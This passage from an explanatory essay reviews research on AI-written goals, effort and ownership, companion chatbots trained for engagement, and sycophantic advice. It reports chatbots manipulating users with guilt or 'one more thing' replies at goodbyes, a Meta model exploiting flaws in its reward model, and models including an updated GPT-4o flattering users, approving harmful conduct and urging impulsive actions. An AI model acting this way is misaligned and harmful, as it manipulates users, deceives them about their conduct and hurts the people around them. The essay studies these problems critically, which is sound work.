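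People nevertheless rated the AI's goals lower on most measures. In the table, "ownership" means psychological ownership, the feeling that the goals are one's own.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Wrote their own goals | Received the AI's goals | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of achieving them | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
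| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | −0.15 (not significant) |

People felt less able to achieve goals produced by AI, even though they thought those goals were easier. Chi and colleagues had expected people to be at least as confident with the AI's goals, because clear goals usually help.

Two weeks later, 332 participants returned and reported whether they had taken at least one concrete action toward each goal. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those who had received goals from the AI. Those who had written their own also remembered their goals more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

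That is a large difference for a few minutes of writing, but it is based on people's own reports. People may be more embarrassed to admit neglecting a goal they wrote themselves. They may also have chosen goals they were already working on, whereas the AI had only what they had written in their reflections to work from.

The participants also didn't ask for the AI's help and couldn't edit what it wrote. People who ask a chatbot for ideas and edit the ones they like might feel differently. And because no group received goals written by another person, the experiment can't show whether the problem was the AI or having anyone else write the goals.

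### How much does ownership explain?

Chi and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the damage came from the loss of ownership. For commitment, it works like this:

1. Receiving the AI's goals changed ownership by 4.19 − 6.22 = −2.03 points.
2. Among people in the same group, each extra point of ownership went with about 0.63 points more commitment, a figure implied by Chi and colleagues' other results.
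3. The part of the effect that runs through ownership is therefore −2.03 × 0.63 ≈ −1.28 points.
4. The whole difference in commitment was 4.53 − 6.05 = −1.52 points, so ownership accounts for about 84% of it.

Feelings of ownership explained between 84% and 108% of the differences in commitment, importance and confidence. A share above 100% means that the AI's goals did slightly better among people who felt equal ownership. The quality of the goals explained none of these differences.

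Those shares are less impressive than they look. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who doesn't feel that the goals are hers is unlikely to say they reflect what she truly wants. Participants also knew that an AI had written the goals, so a low ownership rating was partly an accurate report of who wrote them.

The results for action are a harder test, because people rated their ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done. Ownership accounted for only 32% of the difference in action, and the estimate was very uncertain. The timing shows that acting on the goals didn't cause the earlier feeling of ownership. Chi and colleagues argue that it also makes the direction of cause and effect unambiguous, but something else could have caused both ownership and action. For example, if the AI misread a woman's reflection and told her to train for a race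 she didn't want to run, she would feel little ownership of that goal and wouldn't train for it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do less to pursue goals produced by an AI than goals they set themselves, but weaker evidence that ownership is the reason.

The loss of ownership was greater among people with low self-efficacy, who generally doubt that they can do what they set out to do. The loss, estimated from Chi and colleagues' figures, was about 2.5 points for people one standard deviation below the average and 1.6 points for people one standard deviation above it. This difference is a concern because people who doubt themselves may be the most likely to ask an AI for help, though the experiment didn't test that, since it assigned the help at random.

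Chi and colleagues recommend that people write a first draft and let the AI suggest improvements. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it. They cite an earlier study in which chatbots guided people through writing their own goals. The goals improved, but people were no more committed to them.

### Why effort might add value

People might care more about their own goals partly because they worked on them. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, tested a similar idea with furniture. They asked 52 students either to assemble a plain black IKEA storage box or to inspect one already assembled, and then to bid for it. Builders bid 63% more on average than the others (78 cents compared with 48 cents). Nobody could customize the boxes, so a better fit with the builders' tastes can't explain the difference.

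In a second experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes and bid an average of 23 cents for their own. Other people bid 5 cents for the same creations, and 27 cents for ones that experts had folded.

The effect has limits. Builders rated their liking for the boxes at only 3.81 out of 7, compared with 2.50 for non-builders. People who built a small Lego set bid about twice as much for it as for their partner's set, but the difference was no longer significant if they had to take it apart after building it. The effect also faded when people failed to finish. In *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, Mochon, Norton and Ariely link the effect to feeling competent, one of the three needs in self-determination theory.

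The IKEA effect is one example of what psychologists call the effort paradox. *Effort paradox redux*, by Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, explains that people usually avoid effort but also value it and sometimes seek it out. (Michael Inzlicht also co-wrote the video-switching experiments.) Hidden Brain's *Doing it the Hard Way* gives as examples running a marathon and learning an instrument, which people do despite the frustration. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) apply the idea to AI, arguing that people take effort as a sign that their actions matter, and that they see something as more significant and purposeful when they work toward it.

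The first half of the paradox is easier to observe. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports experiments in which people repeatedly chose between an easy task and a harder one. They strongly preferred the easy one, though some sometimes chose the harder task, especially when the possible reward was larger. People also differ in how much meaning they get from effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, which covers 3,323 people in five studies, describes this as a stable trait closely linked to industriousness. So advice to do things the hard way will suit some people much better than others.

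The philosopher Gwen Bradford explains why effort might matter whether or not anyone enjoys it. In *Achievement* (2015), she argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product, and that the process must lead to the product through the person's competence rather than luck. The product may be worth very little. Standing on top of a mountain is not much use to anyone, but climbing it can still be a great achievement because doing something so hard takes will and reason.

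A university teacher interviewed for *Between Human and Machine* compared getting a well-organized answer from AI in seconds to reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter: "I got the result, but I lost the process."

Bradford's account doesn't necessarily count against AI-written goals, though. Most people would say the achievement is a winter of Saturday walks, not the written resolution, and help with the wording leaves all of those walks still to do. But people in Chi and colleagues' experiment went on to do less of the hard part, which should worry someone who shares Bradford's view.

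### Help tailored to one person

People may feel more ownership of an AI's work when it draws more on their own choices or words. Two experiments from 2026 tested this and got different results.

In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read two opposing articles on a topic such as vaping and then write an essay with suggestions from an AI. The AI drew on the full articles for one group and only on the passages each participant had highlighted for the other.

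The second group highlighted 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the first group. They seem to have been gathering material for the AI more than marking what was important. Unedited AI text made up 92% of their finished essays, compared with 71% in the first group. They also reported less ownership (3.7 vs. 4.8 out of 7) and less autonomy (4.4 vs. 5.4).

Both groups had AI help, so the experiment doesn't compare help with no help. The tool was also unusual because writers had to highlight a lot to get good suggestions, which most personalized products don't require.

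Still, a company that tracked engagement would probably have been pleased with the personalized version, because people spent 45% longer reading and made three times as many highlights. A satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed a problem either, since the two groups didn't differ significantly in satisfaction.

In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) worked with 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. A fifth used an ordinary tracking app. For everyone else, an AI wrote a new app on the spot. One participant's app showed a blacksmith's forge, where the steps she took after meals gradually shaped an object.

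The generated apps came in four versions, depending on whether the AI was given what the person had written about her interests and motivation, and whether she could ask for up to three revisions.

None of the generated versions beat the ordinary app on any preregistered outcome, such as satisfaction or intention to change. The chance to revise made no detectable difference. Personalization without revision was associated with more ownership than the plain generated app (3.49 versus 2.88 out of 5; *d* = 0.42), but this was one of 33 exploratory comparisons, of which one or two would normally look significant by chance.

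Ahmed and colleagues suggest that people feel something is theirs when they recognize themselves in it, whether or not they worked on it. People who had both personalization and revisions reported the most mental effort but less ownership than those who had personalization alone. This appears to contradict the IKEA effect, in which people value things more when they helped make them.

The contradiction may not be real. The AI rewrote the whole app at each revision, which could throw away parts the user liked. One participant preferred the second version to the last. Revising an app this way is a little like building a Lego set and taking it apart again, which Norton and colleagues found added little or no value.

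Recognition doesn't seem to be enough either. The AI in Chi and colleagues' experiment also worked from what people had written about their own lives, but ownership still fell sharply. Joshi and Vogel, whom Chi and colleagues cite, found that people writing fiction with AI felt more ownership of the result when they wrote longer prompts. A person's own contribution probably matters, as long as she can see it in the result.

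Ahmed and colleagues measured everything in a single session, so their trial can't show whether anyone walked more.

### Going back to working alone

Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with more than 3,500 participants to study how people feel when they stop using AI. Some participants used ChatGPT for a first task, such as writing a performance review, and did the next task without it, while others did both tasks alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

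American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* reprints the team's summary of the results. People who used AI wrote longer and more analytical reviews. When they moved on to a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. People who worked without AI throughout stayed about the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, an 11% drop would take someone from 5.0 to about 4.5, which is noticeable but not dramatic.

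Wu and colleagues think AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting. People felt less in control while using AI. When they went back to working alone, they regained that sense of control but reported being bored, so a lack of control at that moment can't explain the boredom.

Contrast may explain it better. Writing an email yourself feels slow if a chatbot has just written the last one in seconds. Similarly, Tam and Inzlicht found that people who had been free to switch between videos or articles were more bored by a single one afterwards. If contrast is the cause, AI makes the next unaided task less appealing without necessarily making the AI-assisted one less meaningful. That would still matter to anyone whose job mixes the two.

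AI can also reduce effort by making further work less worthwhile. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with professional illustrators. AI helped them improve their pictures quickly at first, but further work helped much less. Many chose to save time and accept a worse final picture.

In an invented example, an illustrator working by hand reaches a quality score of 50 after two hours and 90 after six. With AI, she reaches 75 after one hour but only 80 after six. She would be sensible to stop after an hour, even if she loves drawing as much as ever. Her client then gets work that scores 75 instead of 90, and she saves five hours.

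### Drudgery and better work

Those five hours are the best argument on the other side. Much effort is drudgery that few people would miss. Bradford's account seems to imply that washing sheets in a river can be more of an achievement than putting them in a machine. That may be true, but most people would rather have the free time. Someone who stops formatting spreadsheets can spend more time on the part of her job that she trained for.

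*Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, suggests that AI may leave more room for creative thinking by reducing time spent on drafting, searching and formatting, but warns that employers may respond by expecting more output. Teachers interviewed for *Between Human and Machine* described both effects. One no longer spent time preparing materials but found that designing lessons had become harder. That teacher may still be better off if designing lessons is the more interesting job.

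AI help can increase motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites a study in which Iranian students of English who had help from ChatGPT wrote more accurately and were more motivated than students who didn't. Other language-learning tools seem to have helped by making students less anxious and more confident. A student who gives up on an exercise because she can't understand the instructions gains nothing from that difficulty, and a good explanation lets her attempt the exercise herself.

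*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work with AI more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results.

The argument from drudgery works best when a person needs only the result. A tax return has to be correct, but nobody needs to feel ownership of it. Chi and colleagues point out that a resolution is different because its value depends on what the person does next. A wedding speech, Bostrom's example, is also different because it matters who wrote it. People can also differ over the same task, since cooking dinner may be a chore for one person and the best part of the day for another.

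The argument also assumes that people will put the time they save to good use. In five studies with 2,569 people, Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025, *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*) ask whether demanding leisure could provide some of the meaning people now get from work. Someone who saves an hour a day could use it to learn the cello, but apps that require no effort will compete for that hour.

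## Companion chatbots trained to keep people talking

Companion chatbots compete directly for that hour. Apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai let a user talk to an AI character that plays a friend, a mentor, a romantic partner or someone from a favorite film. Some makers of social chatbots have published papers explaining how they train their models to hold users' attention, whereas there was no evidence that the companies behind AI Dungeon and Hidden Door had done so. Social chatbots therefore come closer than any earlier case to what the critics fear.

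### How Chai trained its chatbot

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the method that Chai Research used on an app with millions of daily users. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. Its most successful version worked like this:

1. The company logged conversations and collected 50 million partial ones, each ending with a reply from the chatbot.
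2. It labeled each reply by what the user did next. A reply counted as engaging if she kept talking and didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.
3. It trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to predict that label from the conversation so far.
4. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four replies. The reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.
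5. The company tested the system on live users against the same chatbot without a reward model.

Suppose a user types just before midnight that her boss shouted at her again. One of the four candidate replies tells her that she deserves better and should get some sleep. Another asks what she would say to him if she could. She is more likely to answer the question, so the app would probably send it despite the late hour.

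This method works like a recommender system, except that it chooses among four newly generated replies instead of items in a catalogue. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but generating the replies took four times as much computation.

Irvine and colleagues also compared three labels over 30 days. The table shows how much each one improved on the chatbot without a reward model.

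| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase means about 13 were.

The label that lengthened conversations the most helped retention the least, so a company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the wrong label even by commercial standards. The result also suggests that some of the improvement was real, since people who don't ask for another reply are presumably happier with the one they got.

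Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer because the chatbot captivates them. The app also asked users for star ratings on 5% of replies, but 84% of those ratings were the maximum. Training the reward model to predict top ratings barely lengthened conversations. None of these measures shows whether users were better off for talking to the chatbot.

### What Meta trains for

Later papers describe similar goals. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained much larger models for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters, and depth is how much they use them, counting only people who use them at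 all.

Most of the training signal came from annotators who compared replies by how engaging they were. Meta also predicted whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to select training examples. It released eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and tested each for a week. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

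The eighth version shows how a system can exploit flaws in its reward model. The reward model scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's about 71% of the time, an unusually high figure, but depth fell by 2.9% among real users. Meta then started treating very high scores as a warning sign.

Some of the gains may have come from changes that users wanted. Early versions broke their characters' instructions in 26.6% of replies, and later ones in 5.8%. Someone who has created a character will probably talk to it longer if it keeps the personality they gave it.

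A second Meta project trained the company's general assistant to earn heart emojis. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts in a live test, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests.

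Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so rewarding hearts led the assistant to say goodbye too often, repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Training for engagement therefore doesn't always make a chatbot reluctant to end a conversation, though a reward for continued talk would favor too few goodbyes.

### How time can rise while value falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how a company can make its users worse off while trying to please them. Their example is a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips but may not want the host to refill it. Their model is about feeds of posts and videos, but it can also describe a chatbot if each item is one exchange of messages.

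In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each exchange, there is a probability *q* that her reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the exchange hooks her impulsive side, in which case she carries on whatever her reflective side wants. An exchange is worth *v* on average while her reflective side is interested, and nothing afterwards. The same time spent on something else is worth *W*. Her expected number of exchanges *T* and the expected net value *S* of a visit are:

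*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the exchanges she wants. The second covers those she continues only because she is hooked, each of which leaves her worse off by *W*. If *S* is negative, her reflective side foresees this and she doesn't open the app.

Suppose *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. She wants ten exchanges on average and gains 0.5 from each. The company then makes the chatbot harder to leave without making it better.

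| Chance of being hooked (*p*) | Exchanges per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she quits (19 if she came) | 0 (−4 if she came) |

The company sees her visits lengthen from 10 exchanges to 14 and concludes that she likes the changes, but then she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when *p* is the only thing a company can change, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net value. In this example, that happens at 15 exchanges.

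Longer visits can also mean that she is better off. If the company made the chatbot more interesting, so that she wanted 13 exchanges and was never hooked, her net value would be 6.5. A visit of 13 exchanges could be worth 6.5 to her or only 2, and no one can tell which from its length. Retention gives a little more information, because she stops coming when the value turns negative, but she returns just as reliably for a value of 1 as for a value of 5.

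The model assumes that she can predict what a visit will be worth. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to stop could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also counts only the reflective side's wishes, although people are sometimes glad they stayed up talking when they hadn't planned to.

The formula treats *W* as fixed, which may be its most important simplification for companion chatbots. If a user sees less of her friends because of the chatbot, her alternatives get worse and *W* falls. The formula then gives each visit a higher net value, even though the chatbot is no better and her life as a whole may be worse.

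### When users say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. Farewells were more likely in longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, while the app still has time to change her mind.

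De Freitas and colleagues had an AI model play the user on six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two people read the replies to the goodbyes and looked for emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across those five apps. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

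The audit can't show why the replies were manipulative. A company might have trained its chatbot to keep people talking, or the model might have learned clingy farewells from fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five, even though it had published a method for prolonging conversations. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the experiment, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

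| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for her and needs her | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that she is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before she goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Acts out grabbing her arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell her | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

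People don't seem to have stayed because they expected to enjoy it. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply made them much more curious than a neutral goodbye did (about 68 compared with 51 on a 100-point scale), but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing (about 57 in both groups). People rated how they felt when the reply arrived, so the ratings don't show whether they enjoyed staying.

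A user who tries to end a conversation is trying to set a limit herself, which complicates the third step of the critics' argument, that users don't restore limits by their own choices. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one person whose chatbot had acted out grabbing them and who offered to talk again after eight that evening.

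People stayed at most about 80 seconds longer than after a neutral goodbye, and regular users might learn to ignore the trick. But companies have little reason to drop the most effective version, the "one more thing" reply. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the grabbing and needy ones made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others, while the "one more thing" reply did neither.

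### Loneliness and dependence

If companion chatbots make people less lonely, they might be worth using despite a few awkward goodbyes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better well-being afterward than students who didn't. But in a third, texting another person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The people who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have helped.

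Other trials found no benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion for at least ten minutes a day with people who played word games. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect with others during the first two weeks, which could be a good sign or could mean the chatbot wasn't enough for them.

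*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user.

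In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people with a cold version.

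Some people came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one caused one additional case. They call this pattern a signal of dependency. It is weaker evidence than a diagnosis because it rests on trends in people's ratings over four weeks.

The trial suggests that training for engagement could cause harm that nobody intended. A company that relied on first impressions would choose a warm version and overestimate how much people would like it a month later. Meta's tests of its AI characters lasted only a week. Kirk and colleagues also found that people responded most strongly to a moderately warm model, and that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level of warmth.

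The amount of use may matter as well. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but because every group used a chatbot, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the drop.

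Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by taking chatbots away. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and broader well-being didn't change significantly.

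Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues their questions. This resembles Borgmann's point about the hearth, that a convenient device can remove people's reasons to rely on one another. However, participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment among the 442 who answered a final survey.

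Evidence over longer periods is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still deeply involved with their chatbots tended to have lower well-being, and less time spent with other people in person accounted for much of the link. All three measures came from the same follow-up survey, so the cause could run the other way. For example, someone might have turned to Character.AI because their friends had moved away.

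These studies suggest that time with a chatbot can reduce time with other people, and successful engagement training would tend to make this worse. But none of them randomly assigned people to a chatbot trained for engagement or the same chatbot without that training. The measured effects on loneliness are small, and some people clearly benefit, at least for a while.

### Praise and creative work

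People also bring poems, stories and half-formed ideas to chatbots. In *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, Morgan and Ackerman argue that training for engagement is riskier in this kind of work. They start from operant conditioning, in which the results of an action make an animal or person more or less likely to repeat it, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever that gives it food. They think a chatbot's praise, quick replies and constant readiness to continue can act as similar rewards, and that companies under pressure to show growth have a reason to strengthen these features.

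Morgan and Ackerman argue that creative work requires people to lower their defenses, an openness to influence they call "co-creative vulnerability". An art student, for example, has to show her teacher a sketch that doesn't work yet, stop judging it for a while and take the response seriously. A good teacher encourages her but also points out what is wrong. A chatbot that calls every sketch brilliant would keep her coming back without helping her improve, and with her defenses down she would be unusually ready to believe it.

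The paper presents its main claim, that creative users are more susceptible to harm, as a hypothesis and reports no data of its own. It proposes starting with interviews and then comparing creative tasks, such as writing poetry, with tasks such as looking up facts.

Other research supports parts of the argument. The Chai and Meta papers show that companies have trained social chatbots on signs of engagement, but not that they have trained writing tools this way. Han and colleagues noticed that heart reactions were especially common in a few kinds of conversation, including personal writing, so a model trained to earn hearts would learn a good deal from people sharing their own writing. They also found that the tone of a model trained this way became more positive and bubbly.

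The evidence is mixed on whether opening up to a chatbot makes people more dependent on it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics relied on the AI more than people assigned to discuss politics, by about 9 points out of 100. But Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The two trials used different comparisons and measures, and neither involved creative work.

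Researchers could test Morgan and Ackerman's claim directly by giving writers one of two assistants, identical except that one was trained to prolong conversations, and assigning them either a short story or a set of factual questions. If the claim is right, the training should do more harm to the people writing stories.

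## Flattering advice and who holds whom to account

If a chatbot wrongly praises a user's sketch, she ends up with a worse sketch, but if it wrongly tells her she was right to shout at her sister, her sister is worse off too.

The user is accountable to her sister for shouting at her, and the chatbot's maker is, or ought to be, accountable for what its product does to the user. A company could publish every failure and pay for the damage while its chatbot kept telling people they owed nobody an apology. So whether the law should hold makers responsible is a separate question from whether chatbots weaken users' sense of what they owe other people. Researchers have now tested the effect on users.

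### How often chatbots take the user's side

Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead checked whether a model would approve of the user's own conduct. A chatbot can flatter a user while contradicting her, for example by replying that she did what was right for her when she writes that she thinks she did something wrong.

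Cheng and colleagues gave three collections of text to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do.

| What the models read | Number of texts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Posts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the author to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
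| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions | 6,560 | not measured | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the paper's charts show the gap as a difference from the human rate of 39%. A relative increase of 49% would have raised the rate to only 58%.

The Decoder describes the case of someone who hung their trash on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their trash home. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of trash cans unfortunate.

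The figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because Cheng and colleagues kept only posts whose writers the forum had condemned. A fresh group of readers would probably have sided with a few of those writers. But Cheng and colleagues also checked their results against the judgments of paid online workers, and the conclusion held.

The other rates exclude replies that took no clear side, and most replies didn't take one. For the harmful statements, the typical model took a clear side only 1,432 times out of 6,560, so an endorsement rate of 47% means that about one reply in ten openly approved. That is still a lot for statements such as a plan to copy a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

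### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In all four, forum users had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum users, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change something about themselves.

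In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot treated the actions of a randomly chosen half of the participants as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and did the opposite for the rest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the chatbot's instructions in a preprint with the same title.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the flattering replies than with the critical ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

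| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a friendly or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as coming from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People were also more likely to apologize or admit fault when writing to the other person after a critical reply (75%) than after a flattering one (50%).

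Neither a friendly tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so a notice that "this advice comes from an AI" would probably do little to protect them. Flattery had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and some described the flattering chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

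One possible reason for the effects is that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their perspective, which would make it harder for users to feel answerable to that person.

The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The results therefore compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that takes the other side, and some of the gap must come from criticism making people feel worse about themselves. If the two chatbots moved people equally far in opposite directions, flattery would account for half the gap, or about a quarter of a point on willingness to make amends in the live chat.

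It's also unclear who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, because nobody heard the other side. A woman who stopped lending money to a brother who never repaid her may have nothing to apologize for, in which case the critical chatbot would have misled her. The experiments measured what people intended to do just after reading or chatting, not whether they later apologized.

### Why users' ratings matter

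Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions after receiving flattering replies. Flattery also increased their trust in the adviser, including their belief in its integrity.

These preferences matter because companies use ratings to train their models. In a common form of this training, the odds that a model flatters change as follows:

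new odds = old odds × exp(Δ / β)

Δ is how much more reward a flattering reply earns than a frank one, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. Suppose a model flatters users 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and its reward equals users' quality ratings. In the live chat, flattery raised those ratings by 0.46 points, so Δ is 0.46. The model would end up flattering users about 39% of the time with β = 0.5, and about 71% with β = 0.2. A small preference can therefore produce a large change in behavior, although companies combine ratings with other signals that may discourage flattery.

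The ratings also leave out other people with a stake in the answer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training for the current user's satisfaction leaves effects on other people mostly invisible. When a user asks for advice about her sister, the sister can't rate the answer. The user usually rates it before she has spoken to her sister, so her rating can't reflect whether the advice helped.

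This target differs from the retention and conversation length that some companion apps train for, but flattery could also raise those measures if people return to an adviser that agrees with them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of a case in which this seems to have happened. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

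The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
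- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Expert testers had not been told to look for sycophancy. Some noticed that the model felt "slightly off", but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style.

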